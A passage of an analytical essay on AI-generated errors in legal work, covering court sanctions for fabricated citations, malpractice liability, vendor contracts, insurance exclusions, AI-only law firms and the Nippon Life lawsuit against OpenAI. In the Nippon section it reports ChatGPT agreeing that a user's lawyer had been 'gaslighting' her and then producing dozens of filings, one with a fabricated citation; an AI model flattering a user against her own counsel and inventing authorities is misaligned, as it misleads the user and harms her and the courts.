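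The judges referred the lawyers to their professional regulators. They thought the barrister's conduct was serious enough for contempt of court, which can lead to prison, but did not start proceedings, partly because she was junior and might not have had proper supervision. They also said that guidance alone had not solved the problem, and warned that courts in future cases would ask what the heads of law firms and barristers' chambers had done to prevent such errors.

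In November 2026, two High Court judges called a senior Crown prosecutor's explanation for citing an imaginary case "unsatisfactory", according to a Guardian report quoted in the blog post *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026). The Guardian understood that the case had come from an AI answer to an internet search.

In *Johnson v. Dunn* (July 2025), a federal judge in Alabama went further than a fine. Lawyers from a large firm were defending a former head of the state's prisons against a prisoner's lawsuit. One of them added citations from ChatGPT to two motions that a colleague had drafted and did not check them, although the firm had controls meant to prevent invented citations. The judge reasoned that if fines worked, there would not already be so many similar cases. She publicly reprimanded three of the lawyers, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar.

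She also rejected the argument that the sanction should be reduced because real decisions supported the same legal points. That was "a stroke of pure luck", she wrote, and reducing the sanction for it would encourage lawyers who already feel sure of their conclusions to trust unverified AI. Her answer is convincing, because citations are meant to let the judge and the other side check a claim, and they cannot do so with a case that does not exist, even when the claim is true.

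### Real cases, false quotations

The lawyer in the Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris* (2026) cited only real authorities. The court had appointed him, at public expense, to represent a man appealing part of his sentence in a Kentucky drug case. A member of his staff uploaded the trial court documents to Westlaw's CoCounsel, which produced a first draft of the opening brief. He worked on the draft for six hours and prepared the reply brief the same way.

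The judges first became suspicious because the file was called "CoCounsel Skill Results". They found three quotations that did not appear in the sources cited. The brief also misdescribed two earlier decisions. It described the court as having reversed a longer sentence in *United States v. Washington*, when the court had upheld it. It cited *United States v. Anthony* for a finding that the defendant had supervised nobody, when he had conceded that he was a supervisor.

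The court ordered the lawyer to provide a copy of every authority he had cited and to explain who had written and checked the briefs. He admitted that he had not reviewed the draft properly and said he was unfamiliar with the program. He had practiced for 40 years without being disciplined.

The judges gave him credit for his candour but not for having cited real cases. They held that he had relied on "staff" to supervise the AI's work when he or another attorney should have done it. They also held that lawyers must check output even from "trusted legal technology providers", citing the 2024 audit of the Lexis and Westlaw research tools.

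The court denied him payment for the appeal, removed him from the case and sent the opinion to the bodies that could discipline him, but it did not fine him. A new lawyer had to write new briefs, so the client waited longer for a decision on his sentence. The six hours are the most worrying detail, because the first lawyer had read the draft and still missed both misdescribed decisions, though opening either one would have exposed the error.

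### Both sides at once

In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen* (2026), a case in the US District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi, a lawyer sued a city over unpaid legal fees. Each side had a lead lawyer from another state and a Mississippi lawyer as local counsel. Courts often require this arrangement, in which the local lawyer sponsors the visiting one and shares responsibility for the case. In November 2025, the two sides filed three documents that together cited six nonexistent cases. The judge discovered this herself, and all four lawyers told her they had learned of the invented cases from her December order, so neither side had noticed the other's.

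The plaintiff's lead lawyer drafted her brief with a program called First Drafts. She was the only lawyer at her firm, which had no AI policy. She said she had not known that AI could invent cases, but the judge did not believe her.

The city's lead lawyer was a partner in a Texas firm. The firm had bought research software built for the states where it usually worked, which did not include Mississippi. The firm's policy required lawyers to verify the output independently, and most of the legal training courses she attended in 2025 covered AI. She used the software without checking any of its output. The judge found this "particularly egregious" and treated the policy as evidence against her because it showed that she knew the risk.

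Neither of the Mississippi lawyers knew their colleagues were using AI. One had discussed the substance of each draft but had not checked the citations. The other had not seen these filings before they were submitted, and had let the city's lead lawyer add his signature to earlier filings he hadn't read.

In June 2026 the judge removed all four lawyers from the case and referred them for discipline. She barred the two lead lawyers from her district's federal court for two years and fined the plaintiff's lead lawyer $2,500 and the city's $3,500. The local lawyers each had to pay $1,000. She ordered only the plaintiff's lead lawyer to take a course on AI, because the city's had already taken several. Both clients had 60 days to find new lawyers. The judge had also cancelled the trial, which was set for March.

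### A correction that kept the errors

*Leiske v. Kidd* was a dispute over legal fees in the Delaware Court of Chancery, the state's main court for company cases. The central issue was how a lawyer corrected a brief. The plaintiffs filed the brief on January 22, 2026, and five days later the defendants pointed out fictitious citations, fabricated quotations and invented legal propositions (Delaware Court of Chancery, 2026). The plaintiffs' lawyer admitted the next day that he had revised the brief with a generative AI tool and had not verified the citations. He then filed a corrected version that removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases, according to *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026).

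The court ruled on sanctions on November 13. Bureau of AI's *Delaware Chancery Court fined a Richards Layton & Finger attorney $2,500* (2026), an entry in a register of AI incidents, apparently records the outcome. The judge found that the lawyer had shown a lack of care but did not penalise his firm.

The false correction in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, the Oregon case that cost two lawyers about $110,000, was similar. Vaquill reports that lawyers deleted the invented cases but left the statements of law those cases had supported, and that the judge called it a cover-up. The Oregon total includes the other side's legal fees, so it is hard to attribute the difference between $2,500 and $110,000 to the false correction alone.

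### Dividing the blame

American judges have two main powers to punish these errors. One is Rule 11, under which honest belief in the filing is no defence. The other is the court's inherent power to punish abuse of its process, which ordinarily requires a finding of bad faith. This explains much of the difference in *Withers*, where the judge found that all four lawyers had broken Rule 11 but only the two who had used AI had acted in bad faith.

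The table compares how judges have shared out the sanctions.

| Case | Lead lawyer or AI user | Colleagues and local counsel | Firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Mata* (2023) | Share of a $5,000 fine | Signer shared the same fine | Shared the same fine |
| *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025) | Reprimand, removal, bar referral | The same for two colleagues | No sanction |
| Pennsylvania federal court (January 2026) | $4,000 | Local counsel had to share his firm's AI policy | None reported |
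| *Withers* (June 2026) | $2,500 and $3,500, removal, two-year bar, referral | $1,000 each, removal, referral | No sanction |
| Delaware federal court (November 2026) | $3,000 sanctions against two lawyers | Local counsel at fault, no sanction | None reported |
| *Leiske* (November 2026) | $2,500 | None reported | No sanction |

Mealey's *Lawyer Hit With $4,000 Sanction For AI's Fake Cites* (2026) reported that the lawyers in the Pennsylvania case had cited eight fake cases created by a leading legal research tool. The lead lawyer's $4,000 fine went to a legal aid provider. The judge ordered the other lawyer to share his firm's new AI policy with a Philadelphia lawyers' group as a lesson, according to Bloomberg Law's *Two More Lawyers Punished for AI Misuse, Including $4,000 Fine* (2026).

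The Delaware federal ruling is the most lenient towards local counsel. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that the magistrate judge found three attorneys in breach of professional conduct rules but did not sanction the local lawyer. He told the court he had received the brief at the last minute, but he still took responsibility for its errors.

It makes sense to reward him for that, but receiving a draft late is a weak excuse. A local lawyer who gets a brief an hour before the deadline can look up its citations, ask the court for more time, or refuse to sign. If lateness usually protected local counsel, visiting lawyers would have no reason to send drafts earlier. The Mississippi judge's approach is better for clients, since she treated a local lawyer's signing of an unread brief as a breach that deserved its own penalty, smaller than the drafter's.

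Judges make similar distinctions within larger teams. In February 2026 the US District Court for the District of Kansas (2026) found that all five lawyers who had signed filings with fabricated legal authority had broken Rule 11. It imposed no further sanctions on one of them and punished the others according to their roles.

Firms often escape sanctions, even though Rule 11 makes a firm jointly responsible for its lawyers' violations except in exceptional circumstances. Some judges do apply the rule. Mealey's *Lawyer, Firm Sanctioned $3,000, Must Pay Attorney Fees For Fake Cites, Conduct* (2025) reported that a Colorado judge sanctioned both a lawyer and her firm. In March 2026, after a federal prosecutor in North Carolina filed made-up quotations, a magistrate judge asked why the whole US attorney's office should not share responsibility, according to Bloomberg Law's *Federal Prosecutor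 Used Fabricated Quotes in Court Filing*.

A written policy can shift the blame from the firm to the lawyer who broke it. That is fair when the firm trains its lawyers and spot-checks their work. But a policy takes little effort to write, and the firm also sets its lawyers' deadlines and workloads. A judge deciding whether to sanction a firm could ask how many hours it allowed for checking the brief, which would be better evidence of its care than the policy.

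### Do the sanctions deter?

Simon Willison, a software developer, expected the publicity around *Mata* to stop other lawyers from making the same mistake, but two years later he called that assumption naive (Willison, 2025). By Vaquill's count, American decisions about lawyers' AI errors rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to October 12. In Canada, National Magazine (2026) counted 7 decisions citing fictitious cases in 2024, 80 in 2025 and 51 in the first three and a half months of 2026, and argued that no measure aimed at lawyers had slowed the rise.

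Some lawyers have repeated the error after a judge confronted them. The plaintiff's lead lawyer in *Withers* apologised at a hearing in January 2026, then in March filed two more documents citing nonexistent authorities in a Louisiana bankruptcy court. Bloomberg Law's *New Jersey Lawyer Fined $5,000 for Second Misuse of AI* (2026) describes another repeat offender, who asked the judge for a $950 penalty, arguing that he had already paid more than $73,000 in sanctions.

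Lawyers were also using AI much more, so decisions about them would probably have increased even if each lawyer had become more careful. The share of Texas attorneys using AI roughly doubled between 2024 and 2026. Williams cites a study of 1,600 federal complaints in which the share flagged as AI-written rose from about 1% in 2023 to 18% in 2026. But decisions about lawyers rose about 26-fold from 2024 to 2026, far more than the number of users. Judges have probably become better at spotting the errors, and Charlotin, who started collecting cases in 2025, may have missed more of the older ones.

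The quarterly count then began to fall. Robert reports 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth by late November. Charlotin largely credits better AI models and tools. Part of the fall may be because recent decisions take time to reach the database. The database's total grew by about five cases a day from mid-June to October 10, and by about 3.4 a day from then until November 23. This suggests a real slowdown, unless Charlotin was adding older cases more slowly. Sanctions also come months after the errors. The *Withers* judge ruled seven months after the filings, so the figures for late 2026 partly reflect how lawyers worked at the start of the year.

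Comparing lawyers with self-represented litigants is a rough way to separate the effect of discipline from that of better models, because better models help both groups but only lawyers can lose their licence. If discipline were working, lawyers' share of the cases should be shrinking. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) counted 1,058 American cases at the start of June, about 40% of them involving attorneys. Together with the October count, this implies that lawyers made up about 38% of the 434 cases added in between, so their share hardly changed. The comparison isn't conclusive, because lawyers' use of AI may have grown faster than other people's, which would hide some deterrence.

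Penalties have not risen steadily either. In February 2026, an Ohio judge held two lawyers in contempt, fined them $7,500 and referred them for discipline (Mealey's, *Judge Says AI Conduct Led To ‘Most Egregious’ Rule Violations Ever Seen*, 2026). In June, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, suspended two immigration lawyers from practising before it for six months and fined them $2,500 each. But an Indiana judge cut a recommended $7,500 sanction to $2,000 (Konnath, *Bad AI Citation Sanction Slashed Amid 7th Circ. Guidance*, 2026), and a judge in Maine ordered training and new firm procedures (Bloomberg Law, *Lawyer Who Misused AI Issued Non-Monetary Sanctions by Judge*, 2026). Among the 158 American lawyer cases with a dollar figure above $1, the median was $3,000.

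A $3,000 fine is too small to deter a lawyer who weighs it against the money she saves. Suppose she can save ten hours, worth $4,000, by not reading the 40 cases in a brief. If 12% of such briefs contain a bad citation and judges notice a quarter of them, she has a 3% chance of being fined. The expected cost of a $3,000 fine is then $90, or $360 if judges noticed every bad citation. With a 3% chance of being fined, the fine would have to be about $133,000 to cancel out the saving.

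Removal from a case, a bar referral or a two-year ban harms a lawyer much more than that, so these sanctions are more likely to deter. But they don't influence a lawyer who believes the output is sound, and they don't compensate a client who has to find a new lawyer.

Judges have been more consistent in rewarding candour. In *Fletcher*, which ended in a $2,500 sanction, the Fifth Circuit wrote that it would probably have been more lenient if the lawyer had accepted responsibility. The Ninth Circuit made a similar point about the two immigration lawyers. Such leniency gives lawyers a reason to correct errors quickly, which limits the damage even if it prevents few errors.

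### Disclosure and screening

Some judges want lawyers to disclose AI use in advance. The Fifth Circuit considered a rule requiring everyone who files a document to certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a person had checked the AI's text for accuracy (quoted in eDiscovery Today's *Hallucinations by US Lawyers Aren't as Bad*, 2026). The court decided against the rule, and New York's Part 161 also rejects compulsory disclosure.

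Disclosure might have helped in *Withers*, where neither local lawyer knew that their colleagues were using AI. But a lawyer who lets a colleague sign for him on a filing he hasn't read would probably let her complete the certificate too. The rule would take up every careful lawyer's time to reach a few careless ones, whose signatures already certify their filings.

Disclosure is better used as a condition on people who have already filed false material. The Ninth Circuit imposed a two-year certification requirement on the immigration lawyers' firm. In a case listed by the law firm Ropes & Gray, a magistrate judge declined to sanction a self-represented plaintiff but required a sworn declaration with any future AI-assisted filing, identifying the tool and the passages it wrote and confirming their accuracy.

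Courts could also screen citations automatically when a document is filed. Charlotin has developed a checker called PelAIkan, so he has an interest in this idea and in people seeing the problem as serious. A simple lookup would probably have exposed all six invented cases in *Withers* before the judge began work on the motions. Automatic screening would also make every lawyer's errors more likely to be caught, which matters because opposing lawyers seem to miss them often.

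Checking software raises many false alarms, especially for unpublished decisions, so a flag should not lead straight to a sanction. The clerk could send back any citations the software cannot match and give the filer two days to supply copies of the decisions. The filer would do most of the work, and a lawyer who had read the decisions would already have copies. The Sixth Circuit demanded copies in *Farris*, but only after its judges had become suspicious.

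Screening might tempt some lawyers to leave the checking to the court. It can also miss errors, and a lookup would have found nothing wrong in *Farris*. A text search would have caught the false quotations, but someone still had to read *Washington* to learn that the court had upheld the longer sentence. These errors may be becoming more typical. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) quotes the Fifth Circuit, which observed in February that the problem now often involves false quotations or misstated law.

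## Who bears the loss when a client is harmed

Sanctions against a lawyer rarely repay the client. To recover the loss, the client normally has to sue the lawyer for malpractice. That is difficult after a failed court case and can be harder after a business deal, where no judge reads the documents and an error may stay hidden for years.

In a hypothetical deal, a company pays $30 million for a software business, five times the business's annual profit of $6 million. One customer accounts for $2 million of that profit, and its contract lets it cancel if the business is sold. The buyer's law firm runs the seller's documents through an AI tool, which reports no such clause in that contract. Nobody at the firm opens the contract, and the customer cancels three months after the sale. Without that customer, the business earns $4 million a year and is worth $20 million at the same multiple, so the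 buyer has overpaid by $10 million.

### The malpractice claim, element by element

To recover the $10 million from the firm, the buyer must prove duty, breach, causation and loss.

The firm clearly owed the buyer reasonable care, whatever software it used, because the buyer hired it. The firm could defend itself if the engagement letter limited the review to a list of contracts and this one wasn't on it. Disclosing the use of AI in the letter would probably not help, because a client who agrees to a method still expects the firm to use it carefully. American lawyers also usually can't limit their malpractice liability in advance by contract. The American Bar Association's model rules forbid it unless the client has a separate lawyer for that agreement.

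Missing the clause does not by itself prove breach, because the firm only had to do what a reasonably competent lawyer would have done, and competent lawyers miss things. In the February 2025 Vals AI test, the lawyers got only 39% of the answers right on the hardest contract question. The buyer would therefore challenge the firm's process, perhaps with an expert witness who testifies that a careful lawyer would have read the largest customer's contract. The firm might reply that it had tested the tool on 100 earlier contracts and found no mistakes. That would be a good answer if the contract were a minor supply agreement, but it is weak when the contract supports a third of the price.

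These claims often fail on causation. The buyer must show that it would have done better if the firm had found the clause, and most American courts ask whether this is more likely than not. In *Viner v. Sweet* (2003), California's Supreme Court applied that test to business deals. Suppose the buyer would have demanded a $10 million price cut. Under this test, it recovers nothing if there was a 40% chance that the seller would have agreed, but the full $10 million if the chance was 60%.

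English courts treat the other side's likely response differently. In *Allied Maples v Simmons & Simmons* (1995), a claim over a law firm's advice on an acquisition, the Court of Appeal held that a client who proves it would have tried to renegotiate can recover in proportion to the chance of success. In the example, the buyer would get $4 million if that chance was 40% and $6 million if it was 60%. In either country, the buyer does better if it can prove that it would have refused to buy at the full price, because the seller's response then matters much less.

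The size of the loss is also open to argument. If the customer was unhappy and its contract had only a year left, it might have left anyway when the contract ended, and the clause would then have cost the buyer only one year's profit from that customer, about $2 million.

Causation is just as hard to prove for clients who lose in court. Fortune reports that in April 2026 the Alabama Supreme Court dismissed a family's appeal in a trust dispute because their lawyer had cited cases that don't exist. To recover the value of the appeal, the family would generally have to argue it within a malpractice case and prove that they would have won. If the appeal had a one in three chance of succeeding, the lawyer destroyed something of real value, but the family would get nothing for it under the usual American test.

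### Whether avoiding AI could become negligent

The standard of reasonable care changes with the available tools. In the classic American example, *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats without working radios missed the weather forecast and lost their barges in a storm. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand held that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a useful device.

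Hand later expressed this idea as a comparison, in which a precaution is worth taking if it costs less than the harm it would prevent multiplied by the chance of that harm. Suppose it costs $5,000 to have an AI tool read the documents after the lawyers have finished, including the time they spend on its false alarms. If this would catch a $10 million mistake in one deal out of 500, it prevents an average loss of $20,000 per deal, and a firm that skips it looks careless. If it would catch one in 5,000, it prevents an average loss of only $2,000 and isn't worth the cost. Nobody seems to have measured which rate is closer to the real one.

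Courts may be slow to apply this reasoning to lawyers, because they usually judge a lawyer's competence by the profession's own practice. But that practice is changing quickly. The argument is strongest for using AI as a second reader of contracts, where it can find what a tired associate missed. The argument would not help the firm in the example, which used the tool instead of reading the contract.

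Insurers also worry about too much AI use. Sean Burke, an insurance broker quoted in IA Magazine's *How Generative AI Is Reshaping Professional Liability Risk for Law Firms*, lists the erosion of lawyers' professional judgement among the risks to firms.

### Few malpractice claims so far

Court decisions awarding clients damages for a lawyer's AI error are hard to find. *Imagining Lawyer Malpractice in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, published by National Law Review in June 2025, discusses what such a claim might look like, starting from a sanctions ruling.

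Decisions that mix AI errors with other failings are of limited use for measuring the harm done by AI. According to Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026), the Ohio Supreme Court indefinitely suspended a Cleveland lawyer in November for dishonesty about four invented cases and for other violations. The lawyer owes more than $647,000 in judgments, but these cover neglected client matters and incompetent work as well as false statements to courts.

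Many clients may have lost money despite the shortage of decisions, because malpractice claims take years and many settle privately. The buyer in the example learns of the clause only because the customer uses it, and would have had no reason to complain until 2029 if the customer had waited that long.

### What the makers promise in their contracts

The firm may want the tool's maker to cover part of the loss, but their contract will probably prevent this.

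Harvey's *Platform Agreement* (2026) describes the service as a research tool whose output "may contain errors and misstatements or may be incomplete". Harvey warrants that the service will match its specifications in all material respects and that it will provide the service professionally. But it excludes liability for indirect losses, including lost profits and "other economic loss", and caps most other claims at the greater of $250,000 and the customer's fees for the past 12 months.

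LexisNexis' *General Terms and Conditions* (2026) make users "responsible for verifying any information provided in the Online Services", which the company supplies "as is". It accepts no liability for errors or omissions, and caps any claim at the lesser of the customer's direct damages and 12 months' fees. Luminance, which makes software for reviewing contracts, likewise tells customers that they use its output at their "own and sole risk".

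If the firm in the example pays $600,000 a year for its tool, a cap of 12 months' fees would cover at most 6% of the firm's loss. The firm could recover even less, because both companies exclude indirect losses, which probably include the damages a firm owes its client. For a small firm that pays $6,000 a year, the LexisNexis cap would be $6,000, while Harvey's would still be $250,000.

LexisNexis also limits how customers can do the checking it requires. They need its written permission to let another company's AI agent log in to its databases or search them, even if only to check Lexis citations.

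Both companies accept one large risk by promising to defend customers if someone claims that the service infringes intellectual property rights, and Harvey's cap doesn't apply to that promise. Neither offers similar protection against wrong answers. This may be because a company can control what it puts in its product far better than it can predict how much money will depend on a single answer.

### The "hallucination-free" claims

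The makers used to promise more in their advertising than in their contracts. LLRX compared current marketing pages with archived copies. In spring 2024, a LexisNexis vice-president published a blog post called "How Lexis+ AI Delivers Hallucination-Free Linked Legal Citations". LexisNexis has since replaced "Hallucination-Free" with "Trustworthy" on that page and removed the opening paragraph, which repeated the claim. The web address still contains the old wording, as does the title of the Australian version. On a British page, LexisNexis now claims only that the product "minimises the risk of invented content".

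Casetext, the start-up that developed CoCounsel, wrote that its product "does not make up facts". Thomson Reuters bought Casetext in 2023 and later marketed CoCounsel as reducing hallucinations, while urging users to verify everything. Until mid-2024, vLex advertised that its Vincent AI tool would refer only to real cases. Harvey seems to have avoided such overclaiming. LLRX found little sign that it had ever promised output without hallucinations, and it published its own hallucination rate in 2024.

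At least one lawyer defended false citations by arguing that LexisNexis had given an "explicit assurance of citation accuracy" in its blog post. The court still fined the lawyer $3,500 and ordered them to inform the bar. Another lawyer told a court that Eve, which sells AI drafting software, had given presentations at the firm and described its safeguards against hallucinations. The LLRX study covered only written marketing, but suggests that salespeople and trainers probably made bolder promises in person.

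### Suing the maker

A contract claim would depend on the warranties. The tool missed one clause, but a warranty that a service matches its specifications doesn't guarantee that every answer will be right. Even if the specifications required the tool to find 95% of change-of-control clauses, a tool that missed one in 20 would meet them. The buyer also has no contract with the maker. Only the firm does, and Harvey's terms state that nobody else can enforce them.

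A misrepresentation claim needs a false statement that the firm reasonably relied on. LexisNexis's old advertising statement was about citations, so it would not help a firm whose tool missed a clause. The maker would also argue that a lawyer can't reasonably rely on an advertisement when professional rules require lawyers to check the tool's work. Harvey's customers agree that they have not relied on any statement outside the contract, so they would find it hard to base a claim on anything a trainer told them. Some courts won't let such a clause block a claim for deliberate fraud, but few marketing exaggerations amount to fraud.

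An injured person generally doesn't need a contract with the manufacturer to bring a product liability claim, but American courts have long hesitated to treat information as a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became seriously ill after relying on an encyclopedia to identify wild mushrooms, and a federal appeals court held that the ideas in the book were not a product. Courts had treated aviation charts as products because pilots use them much like instruments. A contract-review tool falls somewhere between a book and a chart. Even if it counts as a product, American courts generally don't allow product liability claims for purely financial loss, which is the only loss the buyer has.

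The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) settles part of this question. It expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and holds manufacturers liable for defects without proof of fault. It covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. Contrary to the makers' terms, manufacturers can't limit their liability by contract, and a warning doesn't make a defective product safe. Courts can also order a company to disclose evidence once a claimant has made a plausible case.

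The buyer cannot claim for its own damage under the directive, because it is a company and only natural persons (human beings) can do so. The damage must be death or injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, or damage to property or to data not used professionally. "Pure economic loss" does not by itself trigger liability. The directive also excludes information from its definition of a product, so a maker could argue that a wrong answer is only information.

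An individual with a legal problem would do little better. If a chatbot gives a tenant the wrong deadline and a court orders her to pay $8,000, the directive doesn't cover that financial loss. If she became clinically depressed as a result, she could try to claim for the illness and the income she lost because of it, but she would still need to prove that the chatbot was defective and caused her illness. The directive leaves national laws on contract and negligence in place, so those remain the main way to recover financial losses.

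### What malpractice insurance covers

If the buyer wins its malpractice claim, the firm's insurer usually pays most of it. Insurance Insider US reported in May 2026, after speaking to brokers, that most policies still don't mention AI, though some brokers had seen sweeping exclusions on lawyers' policies. The insurer Hamilton began adding broad AI exclusions to professional liability policies in 2024, and its competitor Berkley has written one for incidents "based upon, arising out of, or attributable to" the use of AI. *SPOTLIGHT*, a July 2026 market update from the insurance broker Lockton, called such exclusions the exception. It listed Berkley's as a risk for policies covering company directors, employment claims and the management of benefit plans, and Hamilton's as the one that could limit professional liability cover.

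"Arising out of" can be read broadly. In the example, the AI tool reported that there was no clause, but the firm also decided not to open the contract. An insurer with that wording in its policy could argue that the whole claim arose out of AI use. The firm would reply that the claim arose from an ordinary failure to read a contract, and a judge would have to decide.

Malpractice policies usually cover claims made while the policy is in force, whenever the error happened. A firm that uses AI to review a deal in 2026, under a policy that doesn't mention AI, may therefore face a claim over that work in 2029 under a policy that excludes AI-related claims.

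Insurers can also narrow cover less visibly. The law firm Fenwick warns that for 2026 renewals the change may be in a definition or an application question instead of a clause headed "AI exclusion". Law Gazette quoted the owner of an English firm whose insurer wanted to know about "policies, risk plans and what staff were doing with it". An insurer may contest a claim if the firm gave false information when it applied. A firm that tells its insurer that lawyers verify all AI output takes that risk if one of them doesn't, as one lawyer didn't at the Texas firm in *Withers*.

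The table shows who would pay the $10 million in the example. It assumes that the firm has $5 million of insurance and can pay another $2 million itself. It leaves out legal costs.

| Outcome | Insurer pays | Law firm pays | Tool maker pays | Buyer is left with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer wins, policy covers the claim | $5m | $2m | – | $3m loss |
| Buyer wins, AI exclusion applies | – | $2m | – | $8m loss |
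| Same, but the firm also recovers a $600,000 cap from the maker and pays it to the buyer | – | $2m | $0.6m | $7.4m loss |
| Buyer cannot prove breach or causation | – | – | – | $10m loss |

In the second row, the exclusion moves $5 million of the loss from the insurer to the buyer, because the firm has already paid all it can. A client choosing a law firm for a large deal should therefore ask whether its malpractice policy excludes AI. Most American states don't require lawyers to have malpractice insurance. English solicitors must have a policy that meets their regulator's minimum terms, so insurers have less room to add exclusions.

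Insurers have good reason to be cautious. A lawyer's mistake usually affects one client, but if an update made a popular tool start missing clauses in amendments, hundreds of firms could make the same mistake in the same month, and their insurers would face all the claims together. One source told Insurance Insider US that firms will ask for explicit AI cover after a single large case in which an insurer refuses to pay under a policy that doesn't mention AI.

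### Law firms built on AI

In spring 2025, the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, authorised Garfield.Law, a firm that provides its services through AI and helps businesses recover unpaid debts through the small claims court. The firm started with debts of up to £10,000, according to Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm*.

The regulator allowed this on conditions that remove some of the risk. The system can't propose case law, which rules out invented precedents, and it takes each step only with the client's approval. Named solicitors are responsible for every output and for anything that goes wrong, and the firm must have insurance. A shopkeeper who loses a £4,000 claim because Garfield filled in a form wrongly can therefore seek compensation from an insured law firm, just as she could if a solicitor had made the mistake.

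The firm also involves people more than the label "AI-based" suggests. Philip Young, its co-founder and chief executive, told Thomas (2026), in *Future of law*, that conventional rule-based software keeps overall control and that a lawyer checks documents written by a language model before they go out. But he said the lawyers rarely need to change anything, and that having a person in the loop may soon be "more a risk factor than a benefit".

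A second firm, LawFairy, received authorisation in February 2026. It applies encoded immigration rules to questions such as whether someone qualifies for a visa, and flags questions of judgement for a person. Sönke Lund, a lawyer who chairs an International Bar Association working group on AI, told Thomas that such a system could fail to recognise that a client's facts fall under an exception. Lund also doubts that existing complaints procedures suit cases where no individual lawyer exercised judgement.

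That concern is real, but it is easier to handle when one firm is responsible. A client can sue the firm without knowing whether the programmer, the model or the supervising solicitor caused the error. She would still have to prove breach, and a court would have to decide how good an automated service must be. The sensible comparison is with a competent solicitor doing the same job, because otherwise clients would have less protection when a firm replaced its staff with software.

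### Nippon Life against OpenAI

People who use a general chatbot for legal help have no such firm behind them. The best-known lawsuit over this was brought by a chatbot user's opponent, Nippon Life Insurance Company of America, which sued OpenAI in federal court in Illinois on March 4, 2026 (Pierga, 2026, *GPT, Esquire*).

Nippon alleges that Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability insurance claim in January 2024 and signed a release. About a year later she asked her lawyer about reopening the case, and he said she couldn't. She uploaded their correspondence to ChatGPT and asked whether he had been "gaslighting" her, and it agreed that he had. She fired her lawyers and used ChatGPT to try to reopen the case. Nippon says ChatGPT wrote two lawsuits, more than 60 filings and a subpoena, and that these included a fabricated citation (Kalish, 2026, *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI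 Legal Work*). Nippon is seeking $300,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages (*OpenAI Sued for Unauthorized Practice of Law via ChatGPT*).

Nippon accuses OpenAI of interfering with the settlement, helping Dela Torre abuse the legal process and practising law without a licence. OpenAI has asked the judge to dismiss the case. It calls ChatGPT a "helpful tool" that improves access to justice, and argues that a program that predicts words can't have the knowledge or intent that the interference and abuse claims require. Nippon replies that the defendant is OpenAI, not ChatGPT, and that a manufacturer is responsible for its tools. Nippon also alleges that OpenAI knew about the conversations because it monitors them. The case was still pending on October 9, 2026.

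Kalish thinks OpenAI is inconsistent in calling its product both good at legal work and a mere word predictor. The two descriptions are compatible, since a calculator is useful and intends nothing. Nippon has a stronger reply, which is that a company can be at fault for how it designs a product that has no intentions. But that is an argument about negligence or defective design, and the claims Nippon chose depend largely on what OpenAI knew or intended. Nippon may also struggle to prove causation, because Dela Torre was asking to reopen the case before she consulted ChatGPT.

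The licensing claim has difficulties too. Kalish notes that a 1917 Illinois law bars corporations from providing legal services and looks like the obvious fit, but Nippon relied on an older statute written for unlicensed individuals. If Nippon wins anyway, AI companies may respond by making chatbots refuse to draft court papers. Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* treats the case as one about product design and argues that OpenAI should have built in such a refusal. In Dela Torre's case, a refusal might have prevented a lot of pointless litigation. But it would also turn away a tenant who has a good defence to an eviction and can't afford a lawyer.

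Dela Torre, who lost her lawyers, may have been harmed as well. People who discuss a case with a chatbot can also lose attorney-client privilege. Fortune reported that a Manhattan judge ruled that a defendant had waived it by using a general-purpose chatbot to prepare his case. A New York bill would let affected users sue over chatbots that pose as licensed professionals. That would help people who were deceived about what they were talking to, but it would do less for those who knew it was a chatbot and got bad advice.

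### Whether tool makers should share the liability

One argument for leaving liability with lawyers is that they know more about the deal than the tool's maker does. The firm in the example knew that one customer accounted for a third of the profit, and it could have opened the contract. The maker knew neither the price nor which contract mattered. If makers had to insure every deal, they would need to charge for it. Suppose a tool reviews 10,000 deals a year and misses a clause worth $10 million in one deal out of 2,000. The losses would be $50 million a year, or $5,000 per deal, and clients with small deals would be paying for the risks of large ones. Lawyers might also check less if someone else shared the cost of their mistakes.

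The case for making toolmakers share liability starts from their greater knowledge of how their products fail. A maker has records of failures across thousands of customers and can fix a fault for all of them at once, while a law firm sees only its own documents and may not be told when the underlying model changes. The lawyer's duty to check the output also protects clients least when the tool leaves something out. According to Insurance Insider US, Testudo, a company that arranges AI liability insurance, has observed that clients' negligence claims don't name the makers, whose contracts pass the risk to law firms. Makers still lose customers if their products are bad, but they pay almost nothing for any particular error.

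The lawyer should stay fully liable to the client, since the client can't be expected to work out which software failed. The case for sharing the loss is stronger between the firm and the tool's maker. A maker that advertises a success rate should have to warrant it. For example, it could warrant that its tool finds 97% of change-of-control clauses in English-language contracts. If a test on 200 such clauses found 15 misses instead of the expected six, the maker would owe compensation well above a year's fees. The firm would still pay for a single miss within the promised rate, but could use that rate to help decide which contracts to read itself. A maker that knows of a serious fault and doesn't tell its customers should be liable without a cap.

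This arrangement doesn't work for people without lawyers, because no lawyer checks the tool's answers for them. The Garfield model is better for services sold as legal help, because the provider checks the work, carries the insurance and pays for mistakes. Applying it to every general chatbot would probably end much of the free help people now get. A narrower rule could make a company liable when it markets a chatbot for legal problems, or when the chatbot tells a user that she doesn't need her current lawyer.
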